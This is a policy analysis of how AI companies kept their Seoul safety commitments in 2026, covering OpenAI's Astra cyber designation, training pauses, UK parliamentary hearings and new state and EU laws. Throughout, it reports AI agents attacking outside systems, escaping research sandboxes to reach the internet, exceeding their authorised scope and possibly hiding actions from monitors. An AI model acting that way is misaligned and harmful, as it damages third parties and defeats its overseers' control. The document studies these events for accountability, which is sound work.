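| Three organisations | Earliest tests involved, April | Anthropic tells the public, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Earliest of OpenAI's six reports | Incident, October 2025 | OpenAI tells the public, 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |

In the Hugging Face rows, OpenAI's delay is either one day or eight weeks depending on the starting date, so OpenAI and a critic could truthfully give very different figures. Hugging Face had announced the breach five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting.

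OpenAI's framework would shorten some of these delays. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify an outside party, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. A breach like the one in Australia would probably fall into this group and so have no deadline.

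### GPT-6 Astra and commitment IV

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest test so far of commitment IV, the promise to halt unless safeguards keep the remaining risk below the threshold. OpenAI defined the threshold in advance and announced that the model had crossed it.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before. It confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before the release.

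A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

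| What OpenAI's framework required | What OpenAI says it did | Whether they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards during development | Paused some training, isolated Astra work more strictly and expanded monitoring | Yes from August, but earlier training took place under weaker controls |
| Safeguards against misuse before release | Trained the model to refuse, added filters and gave only a small group of testers the advanced cyber abilities | Yes, on OpenAI's evidence |
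| Safeguards against the model's own unauthorised actions | Trained the model to respect limits and added monitoring that can stop a task | Probably, but outside tests give a less favourable picture |
| Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized" | Concluded that it was | Outsiders can't tell |

OpenAI's conduct matches its framework fairly well. It named the threshold, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and restricted the abilities that triggered the designation. It could not have applied Critical-level safeguards before it suspected that Astra was Critical, although under commitment II a company should check how close its models are to a threshold.

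The evidence on remaining risk is weaker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other defences for the remaining 8.5%, but doesn't estimate in that post how often an attacker would get past all of them.

OpenAI also modelled a test on the Hugging Face attack, in which agents could attack surrounding systems instead of solving their task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of cases and Astra in none. In UK AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. Astra may have learned to behave safely in situations like the one at Hugging Face without becoming safer in less familiar ones.

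Astra may not have been the first OpenAI model to become Critical. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents in July found new flaws and successfully attacked "hardened production environments", which is close to the second condition. The company could reply that the threshold describes what a single model can do, whereas the attack took hundreds of agents working together, with passwords that other people had left exposed online. But anyone who controls a model can run hundreds of copies of it, so it makes little practical difference if only a group of copies can do what the threshold describes.

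OpenAI correctly states that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. But according to its technical report, agents running on a different model from the same family broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, 18 days before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI therefore had some reason to worry about the model family by then.

On balance, OpenAI formally kept commitment IV, which leaves it to the company to judge the remaining risk. OpenAI did so and published its main reasons. Whether it also kept the commitment in substance depends on whether its judgment was right, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

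### Pauses and a shelved release

The companies' best evidence of good faith is that they stopped work when stopping was expensive. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Many Astra training runs and tests were still on hold in mid-August because their computing environments did not meet the new standard, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company reported significant costs and delays, and estimated that running the models covered by the new monitoring took 20% more computing power.

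Anthropic said in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had taken similar steps, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, one of its research models gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it had contained the incident. It acted on a much smaller breach than the one staff had let continue in June, which suggests that it had learned from the earlier incident.

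On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the account is right, this is the closest any signatory has publicly come to acting on the promise in commitment IV that, "in the extreme", it will not deploy a model. A company loses more by withholding a finished product than by postponing a training run. But companies also hold back products that are unreliable or would sell badly, and a model that exceeds its authorised scope could be both. The decision is evidence that OpenAI kept commitment IV only to the extent that severe risk was the reason for it.

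### October and November

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

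METR and Redwood gave a less reassuring account on 22 October, in the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review predates some of the new controls, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, but it is a reason to have outsiders check that claim.

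By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Medicare breach, which had looked exceptional in September, was therefore one of many cases the company had found by searching its records.

### Why the record is hard to compare

These figures cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. OpenAI searched billions of agent runs and notified more than 100 organisations, but a single incident can affect several organisations, most runs gave agents no opportunity to cause harm, and a search of old records finds only what the company knows how to look for. OpenAI warns that its six misalignment reports are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

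A company that searches its records can still miss incidents or leave them out. Fortune (2026) reported that in September independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective identified more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised actions. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after others had reported it.

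Comparisons between companies are less reliable still. Most of the detail here concerns OpenAI because it published a long technical report, gave investigators access and notified its victims, and because outsiders searched for traces of its agents. A signatory that keeps poor records of its agents' activity, or never reviews them, would have nothing to disclose and might look safer. Counting incidents against a company therefore penalises it for looking for them. The dates when it learned of an incident and when it told those affected are better measures, but usually only the company can supply the first.

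By contrast, companies want people to know about pauses and shelved releases. Outsiders can see that a product hasn't appeared, but not whether it was ready, how dangerous it was or whether work on it continued internally. They also can't easily tell when a pause ends. OpenAI resumed training 22 days before announcing it on 23 October.

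## Why legislators doubt the companies' assurances

The 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google DeepMind in 2025 accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments with one model. By the autumn of 2026, legislators were more often asking whether the commitments would protect anyone even if every company kept them. A major reason for the change was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. Committees of the British Parliament and dozens of members of the US Congress pressed companies or ministers for answers, and a House of Commons committee called for a new law and a regulator to enforce it.

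### What legislators asked

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security lapses. Both companies replied, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published on 2 September, he said neither had been as open as the members had asked.

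Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. She also asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient, and requested an answer by 18 September.

In the same letter, Onwurah objected to Matt Clifford taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Clifford was the prime minister's representative at Bletchley, and he told MPs that nine developers had agreed there to let governments test their models. A main witness to what the companies promised now works for one of them, though his move isn't evidence about Anthropic's safety work.

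Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked the most detailed questions. On 22 September he sent letters with ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The questions covered mandatory safety tests, UK AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Koopman (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* that MPs also wanted to know what would force a company to halt work on a powerful model.

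The committee published three sample questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). They cover who should decide which models need independent testing, whether companies would accept mandatory incident reporting, and what prevents "a race to the bottom in safety". None is about whether a company has kept a particular promise, so the hearing that followed was better suited to finding out which rules the companies would accept than whether they had followed the existing ones.

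### The hearing of 13 October

The committee's timetable, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), allotted an hour to critics of the companies, an hour to the four companies together, and the rest to officials. The critics included Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who had both worked at OpenAI. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, former employees said that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from raising concerns. People who left a company over safety probably think worse of it than those who stayed, but MPs can ask to see any restrictive contracts.

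The companies then disagreed about how far Britain should regulate them by law. Liam Booth-Smith, who heads Anthropic's policy work in Europe, told MPs that the rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Tom Duff Gordon, his counterpart at OpenAI, was more cautious. He thought some elements should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and that relying entirely on voluntary promises was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models.

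MPs asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a mandatory legal framework. He said the company's priority was working on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed the fact that Britain already has regulators for particular sectors and so was not starting from scratch. Neither endorsed a new law, but Infobae doesn't report that they opposed one.

Dividing the companies into two for regulation and two against is too simple, because mandatory rules vary widely in how much they require. A duty to report incidents burdens a company much less than a law that lets someone block its product. Anthropic accepts a version of such a law. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* reported that, two days after the hearing, the company wrote to the governor that governments should be able to ask a court to block a model posing a serious risk. Anthropic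 opposed any requirement to build a "kill switch" for an entire model, preferring to disable a single agent or cut off a single customer.

Officials gave the clearest evidence. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, said the institute does not approve or reject models and could not stop a company from releasing one, even if the institute considered it dangerous. When MPs asked Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, whether the whole system was voluntary, she said that it was for the moment.

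Byrne told Wired that he had wanted the hearing to expose the companies' differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether it did. But the officials' admissions about their powers don't depend on his opinion. The next day, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said the government had still not decided "how or when it will act".

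### The committee's ten gaps

The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members belong to Labour, the governing party, so the criticism did not come only from the opposition. The committee praised UK AISI's work but wrote that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". It added that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

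The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards. The table compares each with what the companies promised at Seoul.

| Gap identified by the committee | What the Seoul commitments contain |
| --- | --- |
| 1. No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Each company sets its own thresholds (II) |
| 2. No legal power to obtain models | Companies consider outside tests "as appropriate" (I) |
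| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) |
| 4. Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | Companies assess risks during training "as appropriate" (I) |
| 5. No required proof of safety before release | Companies assess risks before deployment (I), but no deadline applies to publishing the results |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | A general promise to share information |
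| 7. No power to restrict or halt a model | The company halts if it judges the remaining risk intolerable (IV) |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nothing specific |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing |
| 10. Too little protection for whistleblowers | Nothing |

A company could keep all eight Seoul commitments without closing any of the ten gaps, because where the Seoul text addresses the same issues, it usually leaves the decision to the company. None of the ten is an accusation that a company broke a promise.

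The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. Developers would have to reassess a model after any material change in its abilities, safeguards or use. The committee also recommends a general duty on developers to prevent harm, new rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledges that each of these approaches has limits if pursued alone.

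### Companies judge themselves, by different limits

According to SCL, developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The committee was concerned that each company decides what counts as unsafe and whether its own model is unsafe. Commitments II and IV of the Seoul text give the company both decisions, so this is a weakness of the text and not a breach of it.

OpenAI's best reply was its decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Duff Gordon presented this as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously, telling MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. His account makes it more likely that OpenAI acted for safety reasons, which earlier press reports had left open. But a model can refuse too few requests without crossing a threshold in OpenAI's framework,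 so the decision is still not clear evidence that OpenAI was applying commitment IV.

A critic can accept all of Duff Gordon's account and still want an outside judge. OpenAI withheld this model in September, but in June its staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, and outsiders learned about that decision only after the damage was done.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave MPs assurances that go beyond the Seoul text about how they would respond if British intelligence agencies or UK AISI warned them about a model. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if an agency produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model.

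The last condition matters because other firms sometimes host the companies' models, and both men said their companies might then be unable to switch a model off. A developer that can't recall a model should consider that before handing it over. The assurance gives a foreign government a hearing, which the Seoul text does not, but no veto, because the company would still decide whether the agency's evidence was convincing.

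The companies' thresholds also differ, so two companies can both keep commitment II yet protect the public differently from the same danger. Suppose OpenAI and Meta build models that give a novice equal help with a known biological weapon. OpenAI's framework would require safeguards before release, but Meta could argue that its model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack.

How much risk the public should bear is a political question that technical progress won't answer. On measurement, a defender of the present system could reasonably argue that the companies are still learning, and that several methods are better than one bad method fixed in law. The committee would have ministers decide which risks are acceptable, UK AISI supply the technical evidence, and the regulator enforce the limits. Ministers may set the limits badly, but voters can remove them, which they can't do with a company's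 risk committee.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

On 16 September a group of advocacy organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they claimed that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do or whether companies were keeping their commitments. (ARI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI regulation.)

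That claim is too strong, because the companies publish long system cards, METR has worked inside them, and UK AISI has published tests. The same letter is more accurate in stating that voluntary transparency measures "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In July, for example, METR could investigate the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but not the company's decisions about them.

The British government has also withheld information that legislators needed. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their latest models before release. The MP said in the question that Google DeepMind had done so with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament. MPs had been seeking this kind of information for over a year and a half, since the science committee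 asked ministers in 2024 to name any developer that refused access.

UK AISI was also slow to meet the committee that wanted to question it. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Byrne complained that the institute had left a request from July unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs would be away at party conferences. The letter doesn't suggest that the institute had anything to hide, but the delay matters because the public depends on UK AISI for independent evidence about the companies.

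The government responds to doubts about UK AISI by saying that the institute's tests lead to "tangible changes" in models before deployment, according to Parallel Parliament. Outsiders can confirm that some tests took place, but they can't judge how much the tests achieved without a list of the changes. Ministers may have a good reason for discretion, because companies provide their models voluntarily and some might stop if the government publicised every refusal and fault. The committee's second proposal, a legal power to obtain models, would remove much of that reason.

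Most of this doubt concerns the weakness of the text, since commitment VIII doesn't require outside checks. A company may be in breach if it says nothing, or if it hides test results without a reason that commitment VII covers. Google's silence about UK AISI in 2025 may have been such a breach, but this kind of secrecy also makes a breach hard to prove.

Casar's complaint doesn't establish a breach either, because the standard the companies failed to meet came from the members of Congress themselves. Commitment VII mentions sharing information with a company's home government, but a group of legislators writing on their own initiative can't easily claim to be that government.

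### Softened promises and late notice

The MPs' question about what would force a company to stop had become harder to answer by 2026. According to the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index, all four companies at the hearing had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Of the legislators' doubts, this one comes closest to an allegation that the companies broke their commitments, at least on the strict reading of the Seoul preamble.

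The companies can reply that they published the changes, as the preamble requires, and that nobody has identified a released model whose risks exceeded what the companies themselves had judged tolerable. Anthropic's position is also more consistent than it first appears. It gave up its promise to pause on its own because it thought doing so would achieve little, and it now asks for rules that would bind its competitors too. But those rules don't exist yet, and supporting a future law doesn't release a company from a promise it has already made.

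Late notice, as with the Australian Medicare portal, is weaker grounds for alleging a breach, because the Seoul commitments set no deadline for reporting an incident. OpenAI's argument that the industry had no clear reporting standard is partly correct, but it also supports creating a legal standard. Duff Gordon chose incident reporting as the first thing a law should cover.

The committee wants companies to report near misses as well as actual harm. This would matter because OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But a regulator that received reports of every minor oddity might miss serious problems, so the law would need to define a near miss narrowly enough for the regulator's staff to read the reports.

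If every developer had to report incidents, a company that searches its own records for them would also lose less by disclosing what it finds, although the law would still have to require developers to keep adequate records. Legislators can set a reporting deadline without an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so this reform depends less than most on unsettled science.

### Whether competition punishes restraint

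Byrne's committee asked what stops competition between companies or countries from lowering safety standards. A company that has kept every promise so far may still break one when a rival is about to overtake it, and the Seoul text gives it no assurance that other companies will hold back too.

Some of the best evidence for this concern comes from the industry. In a joint statement, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Signing a letter is easy, and the signatories did not promise to slow down on their own. But people who can influence a company's plans would have less reason to ask a government for help if they thought the company could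 safely slow down alone.

OpenAI's pauses are evidence for the companies' assurances. It stopped expensive training runs and withheld a finished model while competitors continued. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited such voluntary pauses when they called for tighter rules. The pauses can also support the case for a law if a company can sustain a pause for a few weeks but not for a year. No pause so far has lasted a year.

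Legislators have some reason to be suspicious when companies ask for regulation. A large developer can afford compliance staff that a smaller rival cannot, and it may favour rules close to what it already does. In its letter to California, Anthropic supports one kind of intervention and opposes another. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its arguments wrong, but it is a reason for legislators to choose the rules themselves, as the advocacy groups urged the Senate to do.

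In November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Some employees feared that leaders would put profit first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, and Casar, who wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. Anonymous warnings are weaker evidence than named testimony. Legislators can address this weakness by protecting people who testify under their own names, which is the committee's tenth proposal.

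OpenAI replied that it had adopted new requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic's second remark supports the committee's case for rules on internal use. Competition gives a company a reason to use its best model in its own research, and withholding that model from customers doesn't reduce the risks of using it internally.

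### The case against new legislation

The British government has long held that regulators should control the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. A hospital and a bank may use the same model, but the risks differ, and a health regulator understands the hospital better than a new AI regulator would. Narayan defended this approach in February 2026 before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which includes members of both houses. He said that laws on equality and data protection apply to AI just as they apply to simpler statistical methods (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript).

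Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. He cited restrictions on automated decisions in a 2025 data law and said that many other regulators check compliance afterwards. When she observed that Britain doesn't require AI to be approved before use, as it does medicines, he pointed to UK AISI's tests before release. He considered this combination "an appropriate starting position". Eight months later de Zoete told MPs that UK AISI had no power to stop a release, so the checks before release depend on the companies' consent.

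Regulation at the point of use works well for a biased recruitment tool, where the harm begins when an employer uses it. It works badly for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test, before any product, customer or sector regulator was involved. Sherman's point about existing regulators has the same limitation. The government's phrase "vast majority" does leave room for an exception, and the government had said the previous year that it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

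The human rights committee objected to the approach for another reason. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), it found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. Its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress, not catastrophic risk, so its report is only indirect evidence about the Seoul commitments. Still, two committees with such different concerns both concluded that the law should apply to developers.

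Larter's preference for standards suggests a better argument against legislating quickly. Tests for dangerous abilities go out of date within months, so a statute that named one might soon require companies to pass a useless test. Standards bodies can revise a test faster than Parliament can amend an act, but a standard that companies are free to ignore is another voluntary commitment. Parliament could make testing a legal duty and leave the choice of test to standards bodies, which would meet most of Larter's concern. It could also make rules on whistleblowers and access to models without waiting for better tests.

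Legal compulsion could also damage the voluntary sharing that already works. Companies have chosen to give UK AISI non-public tools and details of safeguards, but a company facing a legal demand may hand over only what the law requires. The committee proposes keeping the regulator separate from UK AISI, which might reduce this risk because the people testing a model would have no power to prohibit it. Some risk would remain if the regulator acted on the testers' findings.

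By late November the government sounded closer to its critics. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told senior MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point" and read to them from a letter by UK AISI. In the letter, UK AISI warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it described itself as "highly uncertain" about this. In February Narayan had welcomed a shift in international discussions from such long-term dangers to everyday harms.

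Burnham wants an international agreement under which developers would disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work. These measures overlap with the committee's third and sixth gaps. In the meantime, he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The companies can still decide whether to comply, which the committee wants to change.

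US President Donald Trump rejects fixed rules for AI. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). His administration has made beating China in AI a priority. In June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two models on national security grounds, but later lifted the order, which concerned foreigners' access to the models, not Americans' safety. Supporters could argue that a president can react to a new danger faster than a legislature can, but case-by-case orders don't tell companies or the public in advance which risks are intolerable.

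American opposition weakens the practical case for British legislation. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could make tests and incident reports a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by leaving the British market or delaying releases there. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, but insists that ministers should not wait for one before acting at home.

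## Newer pledges and binding laws

The European Union and California have turned parts of the Seoul commitments into law, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Under all four laws, a public authority can fine a developer that fails to do what it promised, which nobody can do under the Seoul text. Companies and governments have also made new voluntary pledges, some vaguer than those from 2024.

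### From promise to legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. In the act's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators acknowledge that major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily but add that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, so a small Seoul signatory may have few or no duties under it.

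A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. By the day it deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must also send that office regular summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

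The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most powerful, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a report on each of their most powerful models. They need to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have had to give the AI Office the kind of framework it never published.

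New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. Illinois's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* details the Illinois duties. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

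| | California | European Union | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| I. Assess risks | Yes, with a public summary by release | Yes, with a report to the AI Office | As in California | As in California |
| II. Set thresholds | Yes, but the company chooses the level | Yes, but the company chooses the level | As in California | As in California |
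| III. Explain mitigations | Yes | Yes, mainly to the AI Office | As in California | As in California |
| IV. Act at the threshold | Only if the company's framework promises it | Yes under the code, on the company's own judgment | As in California | As in California |
| V. Keep investing | No | No | No | No |
| VI. Adhere and assign roles | Yes | Yes, under the code | As in California | Yes, with a yearly audit |
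| VII. Be transparent | Yes, with reasons for redactions | Mostly towards the AI Office | As in California | Yes, including a redacted audit report |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' part | Yes, for each model | Yes, and the code often calls for outside tests | As in California | Yes, and an auditor checks compliance |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
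| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines differ far more than the duties. A developer with revenues of $10 billion could be fined at most $1 million for one violation in California, but about $300 million in Europe. The American fines could still matter to a company that worries about its reputation or commits several violations at once.

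Legislation strengthens Commitment VII the most. The Seoul text lets a company weigh secrecy against the public interest in private, while SB 53 requires it to describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Legislation strengthens Commitment VIII less, because a framework under SB 53 only has to describe how the company "approaches" the use of third parties. A company that uses none can apparently say so, as the words "if at all" already allow in the Seoul text.

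Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier AI developers. Auditors must be competent in the safety of frontier models, they and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and their pay can't depend on the result. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

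### Earlier disputes under the new rules

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model before or when they release it. If the law had been in force in March 2025, it would have settled most of the argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google's first model card and its later results on dangerous capabilities would both have been late.

The law also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use. It excludes access given for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Google could have argued that its "experimental" release qualified for that exception, but the argument would probably have failed because Google had offered the product to hundreds of millions of people. Even then, the law would have required Google to state only the extent of outside testing. Google could still have omitted UK AISI's name and the date the institute received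 the model.

The incidents of 2026 fit the law much less well. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

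Under California's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. To establish that OpenAI had to report the attack, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The same is true of the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. OpenAI therefore might not have had to report either of the year's best-documented break-ins to California.

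Illinois cuts the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours but keeps California's definition, so it would receive the same narrow set of reports sooner. The EU's code suits these events better because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Californians can't see what companies have reported because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services only has to produce a yearly anonymised summary, starting on 1 January 2027.

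SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if their job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents and they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so it might not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believed the company dismissed them over their contacts with evaluators. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

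The promise to halt remains the weakest point. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so a pledge to stop at a threshold becomes enforceable once the company writes it there. But the company can also remove the pledge, and then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't require it to wait before releasing a model under the new rules, so it could raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification four weeks later. That is arguably looser than the Seoul preamble, at least on the strict reading.

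Under the EU code, a company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, but the Commission can ultimately restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. California may move in the same direction, though its measures, like the British committee's bill, are only proposals. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

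### The first year of enforcement

Before SB 53 took effect, critics predicted that nobody would check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 dropped the third-party audits that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had included in an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. In February 2026, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

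The first prominent accusation came that same month from the Midas Project, a group outside government, which said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous.

Under the Seoul text, the dispute would end there, because no one has the authority to decide which reading is correct. Under SB 53, a court could decide what the framework required and fine OpenAI up to $1 million if it hadn't complied. The law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not violations of the framework itself, so a sincere misreading wouldn't automatically clear OpenAI. The Midas Project can't take the case to court, however, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

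Plaintiffs in a private class action over the Hugging Face attack accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer fraud law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself on the grounds that its agents acted autonomously. If a court agreed, SB 53 would affect companies even in cases that the attorney general didn't bring. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits under their acts, but California does not.

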